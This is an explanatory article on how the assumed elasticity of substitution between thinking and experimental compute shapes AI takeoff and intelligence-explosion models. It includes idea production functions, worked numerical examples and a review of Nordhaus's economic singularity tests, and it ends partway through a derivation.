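# How the assumed substitutability of thinking and experiments changes AI takeoff models

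## Thinking, experiments and the elasticity between them

AI takeoff is the period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and perhaps much of the rest of science, so that progress speeds up. Economists and AI researchers build mathematical models of takeoff to estimate how large the speed-up could be and how long it could last. In many of these models, research has two inputs, thinking and experiments. Thinking, or cognitive labor, can come from people or AI systems. Experiments require laboratory equipment, collected data or, in AI research, computing power for test runs (experimental compute). AI could multiply the supply of thinking many times over while the supply of experiments hardly grows. The forecast then depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists express as a number called the elasticity of substitution.

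Suppose a laboratory of ten scientists gains a thousand more, equally able, but no new instruments. How much faster would it make discoveries? If instruments never mattered, it might make them 101 times faster. If the first ten already kept every instrument busy and the newcomers could only wait their turn, it would be no faster. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) ask the same question about a million AIs, each better than the best human AI researcher, and find that experts disagree widely.

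The newcomers can still help by debating which experiments are worth running, designing each one to settle more, and trying ideas at small scale first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give this as the main reason to think that labor can substitute for compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the effect in *TasteVal*. They gave human experts and AI models the same eight AI research problems, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. A separate coding agent ran whatever experiments the experts and models proposed, so only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less compute, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems all gave quick feedback, which much research does not. The result also concerns better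 thinkers, whereas the laboratory only gained more of them.

However, someone must eventually test the ideas. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. The skeptic in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that ideas get harder to find, so a lab that already makes the best use of its compute will need more and more of it for each new improvement. The historical record partly supports this. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a 2024 working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labor. This shows how heavily research has relied on equipment,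 but not that researchers with less equipment and far more thinking would have failed.

### The idea production function

To turn these intuitions into a forecast, modelers use an idea production function, an equation that gives the speed of technical progress. It comes from growth economics, where Paul Romer and Charles Jones developed it in the 1990s. Whitfill and Wu write it for AI research as

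Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F^λ

- A is the level of technology. In AI research it stands for the quality of the algorithms.
- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the speed at which A rises.
- F is research effort, which combines thinking and experiments.
- λ (lambda) tells how much speed rises with effort. Below one, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other; at λ = 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the speed.
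- φ (phi) tells how the technology already reached affects further progress.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, Ȧ/A = θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ, which makes the role of φ easier to see. If φ is below one, the exponent on A is negative, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. If φ is below zero, the absolute gains shrink too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the field, cites an estimate of φ of about −2 for the economy as a whole.

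In a takeoff model, better algorithms increase the supply of cognitive labor, whereas in an ordinary growth model the researchers are people and their number depends little on the algorithms. Whitfill and Wu set cognitive labor at L = H + A·K_inf/c, where H is the number of human researchers, A the efficiency of the algorithms, K_inf the compute that runs AI researchers, and c the compute that each AI researcher needs. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a simpler version of this loop, in which cognitive labor rises in proportion to software quality while compute for experiments stays constant.

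### The elasticity of substitution

The result now depends on how F combines the two inputs. Trammell and Korinek define the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), through prices. If experiments become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of experiments to researchers by σ percent. The ratio rises by 2% if σ = 2 and by 0.5% if σ = 0.5.

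The elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, σ, can be measured from what laboratories buy. A sensible laboratory buys instruments until another dollar spent on them brings as much as another dollar spent on scientists. If instruments become cheaper, it shifts towards them until that balance returns. When extra instruments quickly become less useful as the laboratory buys more of them, a small shift is enough, and σ is low. When they stay almost as useful, a large shift is needed, and σ is high.

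The usual formula for F is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ is the same at every ratio of the inputs:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiments, L is cognitive labor and γ (gamma) is the weight on experiments. Doubling K and L together doubles F. The exponent ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1)/σ, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Some papers report σ and others report ρ. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, and a ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83.

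In the laboratory example, the original staff and the original instruments count as one unit each and have equal weight (γ = 0.5). The thousand newcomers raise L to 101, while K stays at 1.

| σ | ρ | Name | Research effort F (was 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | perfect complements | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | complements | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | complements | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | 10 |
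| 2 | 0.5 | substitutes | 31 |
| infinity | 1 | perfect substitutes | 51 |

Trammell and Korinek's example of perfect complements is left and right shoes. One left shoe and 101 right shoes make only one pair. With ordinary complements (σ below one), the extra scientists help. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives 1/(0.5 + 0.5/101), or about 2. The term for thinking is now close to zero, and the fixed number of experiments limits what further scientists could add.

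At σ = 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ). With equal weights, F is the square root of 101, about 10, and another hundredfold increase in scientists would multiply it by ten again. Each input also keeps a fixed share of total cost, regardless of prices. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes and neither is essential. At σ = 2, even with no instruments (K = 0), the 1,010 scientists would still produce about 25 times the laboratory's original research. It is doubtful whether any real science works like that.

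Small changes in inputs reveal very little about σ. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the existing evidence on labor and experimental compute inconclusive, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey is sensible and inexpensive, but in the laboratory above, twice the scientists would raise F to 1.33 at σ = 0.5, to 1.41 at σ = 1 and to 1.46 at σ = 2, and few managers could tell these apart. With 101 times the scientists, F would rise to 2, 10 and 31 respectively.

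The result also depends on the weight γ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory chooses its inputs to minimize costs, γ equals the share of its research budget spent on experiments at the starting point. For AI companies, Ho and Whitfill put the compute share at about two thirds. For research as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes labor's share to be about 70%, which leaves 30% for everything else. Under Cobb–Douglas, the thousand newcomers would multiply research effort by about 4.7 if γ is two thirds and by about 25 if γ is 30%.

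Jaffe and Sherburn describe the better judgment about experiments that they measured as a multiplier on experimental compute, so it raises the effective K and leaves σ unchanged. At σ = 0.5, a laboratory with 101 times the thinking reaches an F of 2. Adding a multiplier of 2.3 raises F to 4.5.

### Three elasticities, one symbol

The σ in the table is the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments within research. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated a similar elasticity, between research labor and research capital, at 0.7 to 0.8 for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Research capital is a broader category than experiments.

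Economists use the same letter for the elasticity between capital and labor in the whole economy, where capital means factories, vehicles and machines, and labor includes driving and cooking as well as thinking. There are far more estimates of this elasticity than of the one between thinking and experiments, and they tend to be below one. A much-cited estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7.

A third use of σ is for the elasticity between the separate tasks that make up research or production. Two of these tasks can both be thinking, such as writing code and judging whether a result is believable. If the elasticity between them is low, writing code much faster does little for a team that is still slow to judge its results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research this way, with some tasks that AI can do and others that only humans can.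 The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out experimental compute. Research in the model can slow down because too many tasks still need humans, or because a fixed stock of chips runs too few AI researchers. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that a shortage of AI researchers is the more likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Modelers often take a value measured for one of these pairs and use it for another. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 for research tasks comes from GATE, a model of economy-wide AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI. Tadepalli says the task elasticities in such models draw on estimates for capital and labor. The borrowed number could be about right, but no one has shown that a shortage of chips affects an AI company the same way a shortage of lathes affects a factory.

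### Kinds of growth

The results of takeoff models describe the shape of growth, and the terms are easy to confuse. Growth is bounded if technology approaches a level that it never passes, as in 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on toward 2. Technology can also rise without limit while its percentage growth rate falls toward zero, as in the series 1, 2, 3, 4, where the rate drops from 100% to 50% to 33%. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In accelerating growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so the doublings come faster and faster.

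A singularity is the extreme case, in which technology or output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek illustrate it with φ = 2 and constant research effort. Technology doubles in the first period, again in the next half period, and again in the quarter period after that. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, technology passes every finite level before the second period ends. Real technology will not become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before that date. Growth can also accelerate forever without a singularity. If the doublings took 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ periods and so on, the times would add up to infinity, so technology would stay finite at every date.

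A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Tadepalli uses the term this way, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a test to distinguish these cases, which is to hold every outside input constant, raise A by 1%, and measure the percentage rise in Ȧ. If Ȧ rises by less than 1%, growth fizzles out; if by exactly 1%, growth is exponential; if by more, growth accelerates. When research effort is constant, Ȧ rises by φ percent. In a takeoff model, effort grows because better algorithms supply more AI researchers, and σ determines how much of that extra thinking turns into extra research.

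## What happens when AI thinking grows and experiments stay fixed

Suppose AI keeps increasing cognitive labor while the supply of experiments stays fixed. If σ is below one, research effort approaches a limit that no amount of thinking can exceed. The CES function determines how high that limit is and how soon research effort comes near it.

### The limit on research effort

It helps to measure both inputs in units of their starting amounts, so that K, L and F all equal 1 at the start. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and the term for thinking in the CES function, (1 − γ) · L^ρ, shrinks as L grows. With unlimited thinking this term disappears, and only the term for experiments remains:

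F_max = γ^(1/ρ) = γ^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the two weights are equal, the limit is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The exponent is 1 when σ is one half, 5 when σ is five sixths and 19 when σ is 0.95, so the limit rises steeply as σ nears one. The table gives the limit for three values of γ. Its last column shows how much thinking must grow, with γ = 0.5, before research effort reaches half its limit.

| σ | Limit, γ = 0.3 | Limit, γ = 0.5 | Limit, γ = 2/3 | Growth in thinking to reach half the limit |
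|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 | none (already there) |
| 0.61 | 6.6 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.5-fold |
| 0.67 | 11 | 4 | 2.3 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 410 | 32 | 7.6 | 14,000-fold |
| 0.91 | 170,000 | 1,000 | 58 | 280 billion-fold |
| 0.95 | 8.6 billion | 500,000 | 2,200 | about 10^27-fold |
| 1 or more | none | none | none | – |

The entries 0.67, 0.83 and 0.91 are rounded from 2/3, 5/6 and 10/11. Small differences in σ change the limit a lot when σ is near one. With equal weights, the limit is 512 at σ = 0.90 and 1,024 at σ = 10/11. If a modeler knows only that σ is between 0.87 and 0.95, the limit could be anywhere from about 100 to about 500,000. Saying that research has a limit therefore means little unless σ is well below one.

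How far the laboratory starts from its limit also matters. At σ = 0.5, it starts at half its limit, so the limit soon constrains it. At σ = 0.91, it would need 280 billion times as much thinking to reach half its limit, so in practice the limit hardly constrains it.

The weight on experiments, γ, matters about as much as σ. At σ = 0.83, unlimited thinking could multiply research effort by about 8 if experiments have a weight of two-thirds, as at AI companies, and by about 410 if they have a weight of 30%, as in research as a whole.

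The weight must also come from the same date as the starting point. If a laboratory with equal weights and σ = 0.83 increases its thinking 14,000-fold, it reaches half its limit. Experiments are then so scarce relative to thinking that they should take 87% of a cost-minimizing budget. Someone who measured γ at that date would get 0.87 and calculate a limit of 2 relative to that date. This is the same limit as before, measured from a starting point much closer to it.

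The result does not depend on which input is scarce. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy of many tasks with σ below one and find that production stays finite even if the output of nearly all the tasks is infinite. Tadepalli derives a similar limit for AI research where human researchers are the fixed input. If half the tasks require humans and the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, unlimited AI labor could multiply research by about 6, or by about 370 if only a tenth of the tasks require humans.

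### The limit on the speed of progress

In the idea production function, speed is proportional to F^λ, so the limit on speed is F_max^λ. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold limit on effort becomes an 8-fold limit on speed, and a 1,000-fold limit becomes about 64-fold. Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks skips this step and treats the limit on F as the maximum speed of AI software progress, which gives about 30 times the present pace for σ = 0.83. Forethought later used λ = 0.6 in a simulation, but said there is no good evidence for the value.

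That limit applies to speed at the starting level of technology. As A rises, ideas get harder to find, and the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to A^(φ−1). With φ = 0.7, once algorithms are 1,000 times better, each further percentage gain is about 8 times harder. This cancels the 8-fold gain from unlimited thinking, so growth could then be no faster than it was at the start.

The level of technology, A, has no upper limit in this equation. It keeps rising after research effort levels off, but with φ = 0.7 each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before. Technology can therefore still advance a great deal even as its growth slows.

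### Three conditions for explosive growth

The growth in thinking has so far been unexplained. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it comes from better algorithms. They suppose that an AI arrives that can fully replace human AI researchers, and that everything except the quality of algorithms, A, then stays fixed, including compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. As A rises, human researchers become a negligible part of cognitive labor, so L grows in proportion to A, and the added labor improves algorithms further. Whether this feedback makes the growth rate of A rise without bound depends on how strongly F rises with A.

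- If σ is below one, F levels off at its limit. The factor A^φ is then the only thing that can still drive acceleration, and the condition is φ > 1.
- If σ is exactly one, F grows in proportion to A^(1−γ). Speed grows in proportion to A^(φ + (1−γ)λ), and the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.
- If σ is above one, the term for thinking eventually dwarfs the term for experiments, so F grows in proportion to A. The condition is φ + λ > 1.

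In each case, a singularity requires the total exponent on A to exceed one. With an exponent of 1.12, for instance, each doubling of A takes 8% less time than the last, so A becomes infinite in a finite time.

Forethought's simulation shows that when σ = 1, a small change in parameters can determine whether software doublings get faster or slower. Its median values correspond to φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights on labor and compute. The total exponent is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the one before. If this pattern continued indefinitely, software would become infinite after about 29 times the length of the first doubling. The simulation prevents that by weakening the returns to research as software approaches a physical limit. With a weight of 0.6 on compute instead of 0.5, the exponent would be 0.99, and from the start each doubling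 would take longer than the one before.

If σ is below one, a singularity requires φ above one, which is a much harder condition to meet. Constant research effort is then enough for a singularity, as in the earlier example with φ = 2. A fixed staff of humans with a fixed stock of computers would also set off an explosion without AI researchers, only later. Whitfill and Wu call this "fairly implausible".

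The record of AI research points to a φ below one. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about threefold, while algorithms have become about three times more efficient each year. If φ were above one, inputs growing that fast should have made algorithms improve at an ever higher percentage rate. The rate has instead been roughly steady, which suggests that ideas have been getting harder to find. These data cover only a few years, but the same test also gives values well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

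Whitfill and Wu therefore consider a software-only explosion plausible if σ is above one and implausible if it is below one. Their statistical estimates of σ fall on both sides of one. Their conclusion depends on K staying fixed. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for each test run, the number of experiments would grow and the limit would rise.

### When growth accelerates and when it stops

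The three conditions describe what happens once A has become extremely large. To find out whether growth is accelerating at a given moment, apply the 1% test of Cunningham and colleagues. With constant research effort, a 1% rise in A changes the growth rate by φ − 1 percent, a loss when φ is below one. But it also supplies 1% more AI labor, which raises research effort by ε percent and the growth rate by λ · ε percent. Here ε is the output elasticity of cognitive labor, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more thinking. Growth accelerates as long as the gain is larger than the loss:

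ε > (1 − φ)/λ

With K = 1, the CES function gives

ε = (1 − γ) · L^ρ / [γ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]

At the start, when L = 1, ε equals 1 − γ. As AI labor grows, ε falls toward zero if the elasticity of substitution σ is below one, stays constant if σ is one, and rises toward one if σ is above one. Putting these three limits into the rule reproduces Whitfill and Wu's three conditions. The right-hand side of the rule does not contain σ, which only determines how ε changes as AI labor grows, and therefore how long an acceleration lasts once it has begun.

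The threshold is easier to measure than its separate parts. Cunningham and colleagues show that when technology grows at a steady pace, λ/(1 − φ), which they call the return to research, equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put the return at about 1 for AI, because technology and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. ε is thinking's share of the current budget, just as γ is experiments' share of the starting one. A company could therefore track both sides of the inequality using its own accounts and benchmarks.

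A return of 1 makes the threshold 1, which ε cannot exceed, so the rule implies that growth would not accelerate at any σ. But the rule assumes that a 1% better algorithm supplies only 1% more AI labor. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and a more capable researcher may be worth several ordinary ones. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect imply that 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises effective AI labor by 1% to 2%. At 2%, the threshold falls to about 0.5, which thinking's share could well exceed.

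Cunningham and colleagues also apply the test to present-day AI, measuring capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks into one scale. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that using AI made them four times as productive. Even if that whole gain came from the 16 points that the company's models had added since February 2025, the gain would be 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising. So AI had probably not crossed the threshold by September 2026, when they published, but it could soon.

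### A worked example

Suppose φ = 0.7, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, and AI does all the thinking from the start, so that L and A grow together from 1. The threshold for thinking's output elasticity is (1 − 0.7)/0.6 = 0.5. This elasticity starts at 0.7, above the threshold, so growth accelerates at first whatever the value of σ.

At σ = 1, the output elasticity ε stays at 0.7 and the acceleration never ends. When σ is below one, ε falls as AI labor L grows, and the acceleration ends when ε reaches 0.5. This happens when the two terms in the CES function are equal (0.7 · L^ρ = 0.3), which gives L = (7/3)^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.83, the acceleration ends when AI labor has grown (7/3)^5, or about 69-fold. At σ = 0.61, it ends after only 3.8-fold growth.

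The growth rate, relative to its starting value, is A^(−0.3) · F^0.6. At σ = 0.83, research effort has risen 12.9-fold when acceleration ends, which alone would make growth 4.6 times as fast. But ideas have also become 3.6 times harder to find, so growth peaks at only 1.3 times its starting rate. At σ = 0.61, it peaks at 1.09 times its starting rate. At σ = 1, the same 69-fold rise in AI labor brings growth to about 1.7 times its starting rate, and growth does not peak later. The next table continues the calculation much further and includes values of σ above one.

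| Growth in AI labor | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.95 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.05 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.5 |
| 100-fold | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10,000-fold | 0.19 | 0.91 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 1 million-fold | 0.05 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 8.8 | 41 |

Each entry is the growth rate as a multiple of its starting value. When growth stops accelerating, it is still above its starting rate. At σ = 0.83, growth peaks when AI labor has grown 69-fold but stays above its starting rate until AI labor has grown about 4,800-fold.

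The example is sensitive to γ, and the value it uses, 0.3, suits research as a whole better than AI companies. With a weight of two thirds on experiments, thinking would start with an output elasticity of one third, already below the threshold, and growth would slow from the start at any σ up to one. Forethought's median values fall between these cases, with a threshold of 0.42 and a starting elasticity of 0.5. At σ = 0.83, acceleration would then end after AI labor had grown 5.4-fold, with growth only 4% above its starting rate. At σ = 1, which the simulation assumes, growth would be 9% above its starting rate at that point.

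The example also leaves out the human staff. Suppose humans do almost all the thinking at first. A 1% better algorithm then adds 1% to the AI part of the workforce but much less to the whole, so the loop starts weak. At σ = 0.83, it produces acceleration only while AI labor is between about 4 and 57 times the human staff. At the lower σ of 0.61, it never does, because experiments are already too scarce by the time AI does most of the thinking.

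### Why the change at one matters less over a few years

Whitfill and Wu's conditions change abruptly at σ = 1. In the worked example, technology becomes infinite at a finite date when σ = 1, but growth eventually fades when σ = 0.95. The table shows no such jump. After a 100-fold rise in AI labor, growth is 1.6 times its starting rate at σ = 0.95, 1.7 times at σ = 1 and 1.8 times at σ = 1.05. A small difference in σ makes only a small difference over any finite stretch of growth, and the abrupt change concerns the distant future.

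The contrast is clearer in calendar time. Suppose AI labor initially doubles every three months, the rate Forethought assumes for recent software progress. At that constant pace, a 69-fold rise would take about 18 months. In the worked example, the same rise takes 14.4 months at σ = 1 and 15.5 months at σ = 0.83, a difference of about five weeks. After 36 months, technology is infinite at σ = 1, while AI labor has grown about 3 million-fold at σ = 0.95 and about 14,000-fold at σ = 0.83.

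Forethought guesses that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 more years of recent progress before reaching physical limits, which it converts to 24 to 64 doublings in its simulation. In the worked example with σ = 0.95, the shortage of experiments ends the acceleration after about 23 doublings. At the low end of Forethought's range, software would reach physical limits at about the same time, so it would hardly matter that σ was below one.

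An elasticity slightly above one can be just as misleading. With σ = 1.05 and a weight of two thirds on experiments, the example meets the condition for an explosion, since φ + λ = 1.3. But the output elasticity of thinking starts at one third and rises very slowly, so growth falls to about half its starting rate and begins to recover only after AI labor has grown 2 million-fold, or about 21 doublings.

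Forethought makes a similar point in its note on compute bottlenecks, finding that with equal weights, values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1) give similar results until thinking has grown by a factor of about 100,000. Calling the results similar is somewhat generous, because after a 1,000-fold increase in thinking, research effort is 10 times its starting level at σ = 0.83 and 32 times at σ = 1. With λ = 0.6, the speed of progress at a given level of technology would still differ by a factor of two, though this gap is much smaller than the one between having a limit on research effort and having none.

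Published definitions differ in which of the two time scales they use. Tadepalli counts growth as a software intelligence explosion only if it keeps accelerating as A goes to infinity, which excludes any temporary rise, however large. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up at a given moment while outside inputs stay constant. They add that elasticities may change and end the acceleration, but write, "Even locally self-sustaining acceleration would be notable." At σ = 0.83, the worked example meets their definition until AI labor has grown 69-fold and never meets Tadepalli's, so researchers who agree on all its numbers could still disagree about whether it contains an explosion.

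Both definitions also miss part of what could happen, because AI labor does not have to grow through the loop. When AI first becomes able to replace researchers, a company may suddenly have far more thinking even though its algorithms are only slightly better. Forethought imagines replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. The extra thinking then has its full effect on growth before ideas have become any harder to find.

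If humans did all the thinking beforehand, such a jump would make growth in the worked example about 3 times as fast at σ = 0.61, 9 times at σ = 0.83 and 17 times at σ = 1. With a weight of two thirds on experiments, growth would be only about 1.5, 2.3 and 3.9 times as fast, respectively. Forethought gives a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based on both a formula and surveys of AI researchers.

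At σ = 0.83 and γ = 0.3, growth would begin to slow immediately after the jump, because thinking would be so plentiful that its output elasticity would have fallen to 0.37, below the 0.5 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Growth would still be very fast. If software had been doubling every three months before the jump, it would double about 14 times in the following year instead of four. Even at σ = 0.61, it would double about six times.

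## Conditions for a singularity in economic growth theory

Economists worked out similar conditions for whole economies before anyone applied them to AI research. They asked whether growth could keep accelerating if machines took over more and more work. Their models have two inputs, capital (K), such as machines, buildings and software, and human labor (L). A is still the level of technology.

### Capital and labor

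William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, combined capital and labor in a CES function. In simplified notation,

Y = [a · (qK)^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, q is the quality of machines and a is capital's initial share of income. Quantities are measured as multiples of their starting values. People save a constant fraction of output and invest it in new capital. All technical progress takes the form of better machines, and q rises at a constant rate. Nordhaus had information technology in mind because the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012.

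Capital and labor each add to growth in proportion to their share of income. The elasticity σ determines how capital's share changes as machines become plentiful.

- If σ is below one, capital's share falls toward zero and labor limits output. The limit is the same as in research, with labor's share in place of γ. If labor earns two thirds of income and σ is 0.7, unlimited machines could multiply output by only 2.6.
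- If σ is one, the shares stay constant and so does growth. If capital earns a third of income, the workforce is constant and machines improve by 10% a year, output grows by 5% a year.
- If σ is above one, capital's share rises toward one and output becomes proportional to qK. Machines can then produce more machines without waiting for workers, which can sustain growth even with a constant workforce and constant q. If q also keeps rising, the growth rate itself rises without limit.

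An elasticity above one is not enough by itself for sustained growth, because machines must also produce enough to replace themselves. Suppose that capital earns a third of income, yearly investment equals 8% of the capital stock, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. If machines became perfect substitutes for workers but were no better than before, capital alone could support investment of only 2.7% of the stock, less than the 5% that wears out. With an elasticity of 1.25, machines would have to become about 150 times better before they could replace themselves. If they improved by 10% a year, that would take about 50 years.

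This explains why growth takes so long to accelerate in Nordhaus's simulation, which assumes σ = 1.25, constant labor and machines that improve by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years. As noted in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also soar even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Machines do not replace labor perfectly, so an extra worker adds more to output as machines become plentiful.

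Nordhaus calls this a singularity and dates it to the year when economic growth passes 20%, but output in the model stays finite at every date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call such growth a Type I explosion. A Type II explosion is a singularity in the strict sense, because output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The threshold at σ = 1 also appears when industries use each other's products. *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2025) studies economies in which every industry has the same σ. In its example with σ = 1.5, two industries depend heavily on each other's products. If each became about 67% more productive, their prices would fall to zero relative to wages. No finite improvement could do this if σ were one or less. Nakano and Nishimura caution that the result arises because the CES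 function allows unlimited substitution.

### Nordhaus's tests

If the economy were on such an accelerating path, signs of it should already appear in several statistics. Nordhaus proposed six tests of production and one of consumer spending, and applied them to the United States. The consumer test concerns the elasticity of substitution between goods. If it is above one, people spend a growing share of their income on the goods that become cheaper fastest, and these goods raise overall growth.

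| Prediction | What Nordhaus found | Sign of acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | The yearly fall was 1.4% in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
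| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell in all three periods | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | They grew by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |
| Consumers spend more of their income on goods that get cheaper | From 1929 to 2012 they tended to spend less of it on them | No |

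Even the two positive results suggest that the singularity is far away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. If the recent trend continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. Nordhaus adds that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share.

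In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusions. They also find little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computers.

The tests are good evidence that capital and labor have not been close substitutes so far, but weak evidence about the effects of future AI. In Trammell and Korinek's reading of the model, AI itself raises the elasticity of substitution, σ, from below one to above one. Data from before such a change would look the same whether or not the change was coming. They add that if AI automates research first, standard economic statistics should give almost no warning.

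### Tasks that machines cannot yet do

Nordhaus treats all work as one input. Aghion and colleagues divide production into many tasks and use σ to measure how easily one task can replace another. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. Within an automated task, a machine replaces a worker completely, but the tasks are complements, with σ below one.

When σ is below one, the tasks that are hard to improve come to account for most spending. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on two tasks, and the price of one falls to a hundredth of its old level. At σ = 0.5, people use only ten times as much of the cheaper task relative to the other, so its share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. At σ = 1 its share stays at 50%, and at σ = 2 it rises to 99%. Economists call the low-σ case Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

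Automation therefore raises capital's share of income by giving capital more tasks, but the share falls as capital accumulates and the automated tasks become cheaper. Automating more tasks also lets people concentrate on the rest. If u is the fraction of tasks not yet automated and capital is abundant, output is proportional to L · (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, halving u multiplies output by four, because each remaining task gets twice as much labor and half as many tasks limit output.

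If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, u shrinks exponentially and output grows exponentially. At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2% a year. In the chapter's simulation, growth also settles near 2%, a familiar rate, even though machines end up doing almost every task. Capital earns only about a third of income, and workers earn the rest from a vanishing fraction of the tasks.

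The result assumes that capital keeps up with automation and that automation is the only form of technical progress. If tasks become automatable faster than the economy can build machines to do them, capital becomes the scarce input and earns nearly all income. If technology also improves in general, growth can accelerate for as long as automation continues, even with σ below one. Jones and Tonetti examine this second possibility in detail.

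### When machines do the research

Aghion and colleagues then apply the task model to the idea production function. The scarce input is now human researchers, and capital does the automated research tasks.

If σ between research tasks is below one and φ is also below one, a single round of automation speeds up research for a while but does not change the long-run growth rate. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If σ is 0.5 and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, the effective number of researchers grows by 2% a year. Technology then grows at 2%/(1 − φ), which is 0.67% a year if φ is −2.

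Aghion and colleagues expect explosive growth "under fairly general conditions" when σ is above one, even without further automation, because ordinary investment would be enough. The absence of such an explosion so far is one reason they treat σ below one as the natural case. But this argument is weaker if φ is negative. When σ is above one, capital eventually dominates research, and the model approaches one in which machines do all the research, which has a singularity only if φ is above zero. The absence of an explosion could therefore mean that σ is below one in research, or only that ideas are getting harder to find.

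The condition on φ follows from two equations. When machines do all the research but people still produce the goods, output is A · L. If people save a fraction s of output and capital does not wear out, then

Ȧ = K · A^φ

K̇ = s · L · A

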